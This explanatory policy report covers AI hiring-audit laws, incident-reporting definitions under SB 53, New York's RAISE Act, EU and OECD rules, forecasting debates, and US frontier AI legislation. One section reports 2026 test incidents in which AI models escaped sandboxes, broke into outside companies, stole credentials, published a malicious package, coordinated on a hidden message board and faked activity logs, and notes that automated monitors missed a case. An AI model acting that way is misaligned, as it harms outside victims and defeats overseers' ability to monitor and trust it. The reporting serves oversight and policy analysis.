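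Even a complete set of audits would leave gaps. Employers that use the same software may pool their data for a joint audit. If ten employers each have 100 female and 100 male applicants, nine might each select 50 women and 50 men while the tenth selects 20 women and 40 men, a ratio of 0.5. The pooled figures would be 470 women and 490 men out of 1,000 each, a ratio of 0.96, and the tenth employer could post that result as its own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the software, what other evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found problems with the reliability of the data and the selection of groups the audits include, although their company sells software for complying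 with the law.

An audit also covers only the step where the employer uses the software. A program may choose fairly among résumés before a biased manager conducts the interviews. Employers don't have to report how applicants fare when people do the screening. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York. Applicants for those jobs no longer face any bias in the software, but the recruiters who took over may be more or less biased than it was.

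To estimate the law's effect, a researcher would need data on the race and sex of the people employers hired before and after it took effect, and preferably the same data for similar employers elsewhere. The council did not require employers to report this data, and it did not create a central register of the audits. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such software affects hiring, but only for the city's own employees.

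Other states have addressed different parts of the problem. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it does not require audits. Connecticut modeled its rules partly on New York's. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants about the software, its purpose and the data it uses, but they will not have to calculate an impact ratio.

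## Reporting AI incidents

An employer in New York City that uses hiring software must publish a yearly audit of it, but does not have to tell the city if it discovers that the software has been rejecting women for months. Laws on the most advanced AI models do require developers to report incidents. People who worry about catastrophes, about present harms or about rival countries can all support that requirement, but they have different incidents in mind.

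### What counts as an incident

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents." The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
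- People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk." Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a virus, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

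Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

The legislators wrote that prompt reports would help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerged that might threaten the public. But deception is the only trigger that does not require an injury or enormous damage first, so most reports would come too late to serve as warnings. The definition also does little for people worried about rival countries. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury. (The same law's whistleblower section has a slightly broader definition, under which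 theft that causes a loss of property is enough.)

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, described in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, also covered incidents that only showed an increased risk of critical harm, which included some near misses. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted California's approach, which gives developers 15 days to report and requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025), legislative leaders insisted on a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report that begins once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

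They won on both points, but the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's four kinds of incident. New York will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but about the same narrow set of events.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

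Providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for hiring software and similar systems until as late as December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines for them, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

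The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has published a definition of "AI incident" for governments and researchers to share. It resembles the European one, but the harm need not be serious, and it also covers breaches of labor rights and harm to communities. The OECD has a separate category, "AI hazard," for near misses, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

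The definitions give very different answers for the same three events:

| Event | California and New York | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software discriminates against women | No | Yes, once the duty applies | Possibly, if the software runs on such a model | Incident |
| A chatbot contributes to a minor's death | Probably not | Usually not, since few chatbots count as high-risk | Yes, if the chatbot runs on such a model | Incident |
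| A model breaks into an outside company's system during a test and injures nobody | Only if it also deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk | No | Possibly, depending on the damage and whether the model is on the market | Incident or hazard, depending on the harm |

The answer for the chatbot under California's law is a little uncertain because the law does not define loss of control. A bereaved family could argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide is out of its developer's control, though the developer would surely dispute that. Only the OECD's definition clearly covers all three events, but it does not require anyone to report incidents.

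### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then adds many of the reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation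 within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them and publishes its findings. Aviation thus has separate systems for learning from near misses and for publicly investigating crashes.

The American state laws on AI combine features of the two systems in a way that suits neither purpose very well. They leave out most near misses, which are the main thing people learn from in aviation, and they carry penalties. They also keep the reports from the public. According to CalMatters (2025), California's are exempt from records requests, and passages may be removed as trade secrets even from the copies that go to legislators and the governor. The state will publish only anonymized and aggregated information each year, so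 other developers may not learn enough about an incident to avoid a similar one.

Copying aviation's reporting system would not be simple either. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing the name from a report protects the person who wrote it. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed report of an escaped model might identify the company even without a name.

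Parents whose child has died after months of talking to a chatbot may care more about holding the company accountable than about learning from the incident. A report meant for accountability should name the company and be available to the public and the courts. But a company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers write the report, and may avoid investigating anything it would then have to disclose.

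An early-warning system needs fast reports that include near misses and reach someone who can act on them. California's SB 53 moved toward this purpose as it went through the legislature. In July 2025, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, who takes companies to court. By September, it sent them to the state's emergency office instead, and the Assembly's later analysis describes the aim as tracking and addressing severe events in time. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. The attorney general still handles penalties, and the emergency office can share reports with other agencies.

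Someone who mainly wants intelligence about rival countries would ask for every attempted theft of model weights to be reported secretly to federal agencies. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the federal government and directs them to consider national security when they do, but this is of limited use because most thefts would never lead to a report.

Public databases partly make up for what the laws leave out. The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, collects cases from news stories and public submissions, and the OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds them in the news. Both include discrimination and harm to children as well as failures of advanced models. But their counts partly reflect what journalists choose to cover, and neither can include incidents known only inside a company.

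### How the break-ins of 2026 became known

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an automated intruder had carried out more than 17,000 actions against it within hours. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The test environment could reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials, to look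 for the answers to the test.

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a secret message board set up by other agents, around 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI let the two groups examine only 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to judge how well the company had responded.

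OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. It told the organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The earliest break-in dated from April, and neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

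In all three cases Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open in the setup. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model stole and used that company's credentials. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it recognized that the target was real.

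In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its earlier search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the break-ins as mostly an operational failure by people, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it judged that the models had also been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the PyPI case and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

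On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Later that month, CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and in September The Indian Express reported Google's first known case in *Gemini hacked three companies*. Also in September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

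The public learned of the break-ins from a victim, a government tester, journalists and the companies themselves. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, KQED warned that other companies' silence did not prove they had none. Meta and Google soon disclosed failures of their own.

This sequence is also good evidence that publicity helps companies learn. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, citing it as the reason. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with the state of California, Anthropic might not have started a review, and its victims might still not know.

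### Did any law require a report?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either. New York's law was not yet in force.

This reading seems right for Anthropic's cases. Cyberattacks without human oversight are among the risks SB 53 addresses, but these attacks injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Anthropic also found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

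The OpenAI case is more doubtful. KQED explains that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior." OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive it. Faking activity logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the episode did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, a phrase the law does not explain. Snow gave his opinion about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

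The office is right that a very broad rule could bring in more reports than it can handle. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and only four incidents were serious. But a narrower rule could cover any case in which a model gains unauthorized access to a system outside the company, whether or not anyone suffers harm. It would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims, but not millions of harmless test runs.

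A shorter reporting deadline would have made much less difference than a broader definition. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July and made them public on 30 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 27 July, while California's 15-day deadline would have allowed the company until August. The longer delay came before the discovery. The April break-in went unnoticed for about three months and the January one for about seven. Both deadlines run only from when a developer learns of an incident, and neither state expressly requires developers to search past test records.

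Searching transcripts can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the transcripts and found that they would have missed the PyPI case, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A report filed soon after discovery may also be wrong about the cause, as Anthropic's first account partly was. California and New York allow developers to amend their reports when they learn more, but do not require it.

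Victims of a hack may have had a stricter duty to disclose it than the companies whose models carried it out. California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches, KQED notes, but no similar rule required developers to tell the public that their models had caused one.

### What California has received, and what changed

The emergency office has a secure portal where developers and the public can submit reports, but its page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, doesn't give the number received. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's list of agency reports. New York's first summary is due a year later.

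If California's summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing serious happened, the definition excluded what happened, or companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The emergency office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review reports from the public, including any from victims.

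The break-ins changed some positions. OpenAI had opposed an earlier, stricter Californian bill, but it now asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the OpenAI attack, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*). Legislators began work on stricter laws. In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, advised California in *Trust but Verify* to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

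Anthropic tightened its test environments and gave METR much wider access than OpenAI had allowed, including permission for employees to share confidential information. It also promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behavior, with clear criteria for what it will disclose and when. This could reveal the near misses that SB 53 leaves out, but the company will choose the criteria itself, and other developers don't have to do the same.

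All of these changes concern advanced models that escape control or attack computer systems. SB 53 still does not require a company to report that its hiring software discriminates, and it probably does not require a company to report that its chatbot contributed to a child's death.

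## Researchers with opposite forecasts who endorsed the same policies

People who want companies to report AI incidents may disagree about which incidents matter because they have different aims. Other supporters of AI safety measures share the aim of preventing harm from advanced AI but disagree about what AI will be able to do and how soon. In November 2025, researchers who had published two well-known and contradictory forecasts set out what they agreed on, including several policies, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

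### Two forecasts

Both forecasts came out in April 2025. *AI 2027*, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

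The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecasts a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research produces better AI, which then does the research faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasts that this loop will begin within two to ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI. In a guide to their argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Before a new ability affects society, companies have to build products around it, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws often have to change. For example, American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay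 are obvious.

The two sides also disagree about current AI adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that courts and insurers still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about individuals. The AI Futures Project answered that many professionals had started using AI before their institutions adopted it, and cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize the hours, while the AI Futures Project thinks hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Its forecast also depends on rapid adoption only by the AI companies, the government and the military, not by every hospital.

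### What they agreed to support

Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in their guide why a middle ground was hard to find. Each forecast rests on a coherent account of how technology affects society, so anyone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. But they also thought that common ground on policy mattered more than shared beliefs, much as Sunstein had said about judges.

The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find hardly any. Carlini then wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

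Five of the policies concern information about AI and the ability to act on it. The essay seldom says which side wants a policy for which reason, but most of the reasons below follow from what the two sides have written elsewhere. (The reasons for protecting whistleblowers are the least certain.)

| Shared policy | Why the *AI 2027* authors would want it | Why Narayanan and Kapoor would want it |
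|---|---|---|
| Developers must disclose their safety measures and should explain why they think their systems are safe | Outsiders need to know what a company's most capable systems can do | Nobody can predict how AI will affect society, so governments need information to adapt |
| Independent auditors regularly evaluate systems during training and at the end of it | A system may become dangerous before its release | Audits can reveal failures before they cause accidents |
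| Whistleblowers get stronger protection, and independent researchers get legal safe harbors | Employees may be the first to see a sudden jump in capabilities | Employees and researchers can reveal faults in systems that people already use |
| Governments build the expertise to follow AI and evaluate models | Officials need to recognize when AI is starting to automate AI research | Many defenses, such as email filters against phishing, lie outside AI companies, and governments can help coordinate them |
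| Governments watch for rapid progress in secret | They expect rapid progress, and secrecy would prevent oversight | They don't expect it, but they admit that their thesis might be wrong |

Narayanan and Kapoor support the fifth policy as insurance against being wrong, which they concede is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They also think openness about AI development would be useful even if that never happens. Audits during training fit their argument less well, since they think the risks arise mainly at deployment.

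The essay adds that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that AI's spread through the economy is generally good. Wider use teaches people about AI's weaknesses and helps defenders prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. These benefits give the *AI 2027* researchers reason to support it, though they might seem unlikely to.

The list leaves out more divisive measures, such as a pause in AI development, a licensing system or a compute threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in their guide that even the relatively easy policies would be very hard to carry out, and that if governments could not manage these, there was little hope for the more radical ones.

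### Whether other safeguards can replace alignment

Alignment is the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations. All the authors agree that nobody has solved it, that tests may fail to detect misaligned behavior, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also support developing controls that would work even on a misaligned system, such as monitoring and limits on what it can do.

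The researchers disagree about how long such controls will be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and doesn't seem particularly hard. They compare the problem to phishing, where filters, secure browsers and trained users work better than trying to stop criminals from composing emails.

*AI 2027* says controls are useful for weaker systems and can buy time, but expects them to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. The AI Futures Project compares this to espionage. Even with excellent computer security, the CIA has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. A very capable AI that wanted to defeat its controls would be more like a spy inside the agency than a phishing email.

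Because of this disagreement, they could draw different conclusions from an audit they had both asked for. Suppose auditors examine a system that is better than any human at hacking, and find excellent monitoring but no good evidence that it is aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor might consider the system safe enough to use under those controls, but *AI 2027* probably would not.

### What they both predicted

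The authors agreed on several predictions as well as policies. They thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

They also thought that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. By this they meant AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely." Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, all two to four years later than their estimates when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade.

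One of the shared predictions, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, has already failed in mathematics. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, with no human input. The algorithm overturned a standard assumption about how hard such problems are. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and was made with AI.

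Experts had not expected this so soon either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the proof came about a year after the report.

A defender of the prediction could reply that mathematics is not science in the essay's sense, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. The prediction could then still hold for fields such as biology, but it would be much narrower than the one in the essay.

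The failed prediction is weak evidence about which of the two forecasts is right, because both sides made it. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said in advance that their argument did not depend on AI capabilities stalling. They expect the effects of AI to be slow even if its abilities grow quickly, so they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. The failure doesn't undermine the shared policies either. The case for audits and disclosure does not depend on AI being bad at mathematics until 2029, and faster progress makes the information more urgent.

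The *AI 2027* forecasters have become a little more confident in their forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their expected dates moved slightly earlier and that they thought their model and evidence had noticeably improved. The model first predicts when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

In the November essay, the two sides said they were working on metrics that would show which forecast was coming true. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system that would detect when agents became capable enough to transform a particular field. They thought such abilities would be necessary for large effects on society, but not always sufficient.

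### An earlier search for deciding questions

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had tried to find indicators for a similar disagreement. It published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The institute recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

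Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks the participants debated online and in moderated video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants looked for "cruxes," questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. For each of the most promising cruxes, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes."

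The two groups learned to describe each other's arguments well, but hardly changed their minds. The median skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10 percent at the start and 0.12 percent at the end. The median estimate among concerned participants fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public responding more to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

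The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, the research group that later investigated OpenAI's models' attack on Hugging Face, or a similar project would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One pair shows how little even this question would help. A skeptic with the alias Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer was yes, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely move. If the answer was no, it would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining their forecasts gives a 22.2 percent chance of a yes, so the gap they should expect afterwards is

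0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Answering the question would therefore close about one point of the gap, or roughly 5 percent. The two would move closer only if the dangerous abilities did not appear. Evidence of danger would make both more worried but leave them further apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives a reason to expect such a small effect. If one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

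Each group's most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried, while the concerned group would learn most if well-known alignment researchers became less worried. The median skeptic would not react to a change in the alignment researchers' views, so that question would probably widen the gap between the groups.

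Another question was whether the United States would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The median concerned participant thought this 80 percent likely and the median skeptic 10 percent, but the answer would not change either one's estimate of the risk. They may still have thought testing was useful. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that a regulation might reduce the risk, but its adoption might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for the government to act, and these two effects could cancel out.

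Progress in mathematics would not have done much to settle the disagreement either. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the median concerned participant would estimate a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with about 24 percent if it did not. The median skeptic would stay close to 0.1 percent either way. Only 22 participants made these forecasts, and they spent only about ten minutes on each, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the figures are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a breakthrough should change people's opinions only slightly.

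The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a collapse in population or a severe fall in well-being within a thousand years, the concerned group said 40 percent and the skeptics 30 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

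Some skeptics also thought their low estimates were high enough to justify action. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'." People who reason this way can support the same safety measures without agreeing on the forecast, though they may disagree about how much the measures should cost.

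### What the institute has learned since

Later studies have looked more closely at self-improving AI, on which *AI 2027* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR describes a pilot survey it ran with the institute. The survey asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much progress would speed up, and how society would change, in several hypothetical situations.

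The institute also began regularly asking a larger panel of experts for forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel returned for the first time to a question from its first round, about how AI would affect society by 2040. Repeating a question can show whether experts' forecasts move closer together as evidence accumulates.

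In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and later recruited the skeptics from among them. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached it in July 2025.

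Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who predicted the near future well were about as worried about the long-term risks as those who predicted it badly. The experts did better on the AI questions, so a score based only on those might have favored the more worried participants. That would still be limited reason to trust the experts' greater fear of catastrophe, because predicting an Olympiad result three years ahead is a very different task from predicting whether humanity will survive the century.

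## US frontier AI law from 2024 to 2026: from disclosure to binding standards

The researchers behind the two forecasts agreed that AI companies should disclose their safety measures. California, New York and Illinois made disclosure the law because enough American politicians, companies and campaigners also supported it. In 2026 many of them decided that disclosure was not enough, but they could not agree on what to add.

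### A veto and a narrower law

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After legislators amended it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

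Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models.

He also asked a group of experts for advice. The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reports that their 2025 report criticized the industry's secrecy about its data, safety practices and pre-release testing. The experts wanted protection for whistleblowers, more information for the public, and outside evaluations of models, with legal protection for the researchers who conduct them.

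SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, adopted only part of this advice. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a limit on that risk. It also doesn't require yearly audits, the ability to shut a model down, or the reasonable care that SB 1047 required. Legislators narrowed the bill's protections for people who report dangers, which covered contractors and employees in July 2025 but only employees by September. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law had lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied.

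The narrower law won over several people and companies who had resisted SB 1047, though they wanted different things from it. Newsom treated it as evidence that rules need not hurt business. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued a year later, twice calls California's technology laws proof that safeguards are compatible with economic growth. Anthropic now openly supported the law, arguing that without a legal duty, competition might tempt laboratories to disclose less. OpenAI and Meta spoke approvingly of the law after Newsom signed it, and OpenAI described it as a path toward consistency with federal rules.

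SB 53's sponsors were Encode, which began as a youth movement; the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues. The bill also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. People who mainly wanted universities to have access to computing power could support the bill for that alone, so the bill was partly a bargain. Its disclosure rules were closer to an incompletely theorized agreement, since each backer could want them for a different reason.

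It helped that disclosure required little extra from the companies. As Anthropic pointed out at the time, the leading laboratories already published safety frameworks. In 2023 OpenAI had called for the government to license powerful models, but the political mood later turned against regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks.

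New York and Illinois soon followed California with laws that, as the American Enterprise Institute's comparison found, have the same core.

### A letter from twenty organizations

On 16 September 2026, ARI and nineteen other organizations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The groups had reason to hurry because Gold (2026) had reported six days earlier, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week.

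Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which advocate for consumers, signed the letter. So did Common Cause and Issue One, which campaign to improve American democracy, and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life. Other signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which worry that AI could wipe out humanity, and two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Among the individuals who signed were Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind New York's RAISE Act. No AI company or labor union signed.

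The letter makes three main demands:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set safety standards that are mandatory and enforceable.
- Advanced models and the way companies develop them should undergo independent evaluations, which companies must not be able to refuse.
- Federal law should be a strong minimum that leaves states free to add rules of their own.

The groups call these safeguards the least they would accept. They give one sentence to whistleblower protections and rules for children's chatbots, which they say deserve attention but are not part of the minimum. This was a concession by Common Sense Media, which had campaigned about chatbots all year.

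The letter warns of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." It also cites AI models that escaped oversight and committed cybercrimes, companies that were not fully open about such incidents, and products that endanger their users. It appeals to national security and to "the future of American communities," a phrase vague enough for almost anyone to accept. It does not mention discrimination, lost jobs or competition with China.

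In Sunstein's examples, people support a rule and leave out their deepest reasons. Here, consumer and family groups signed a statement about risks to all of humanity, so the agreement covered somewhat more of the reasons than usual. The word "plausibly" probably made signing easier for anyone who doubted that AI would cause extinction. The signers also distrusted the companies. A parent angry about a chatbot and a researcher who fears extinction can both believe that AI companies should not write their own safety rules.

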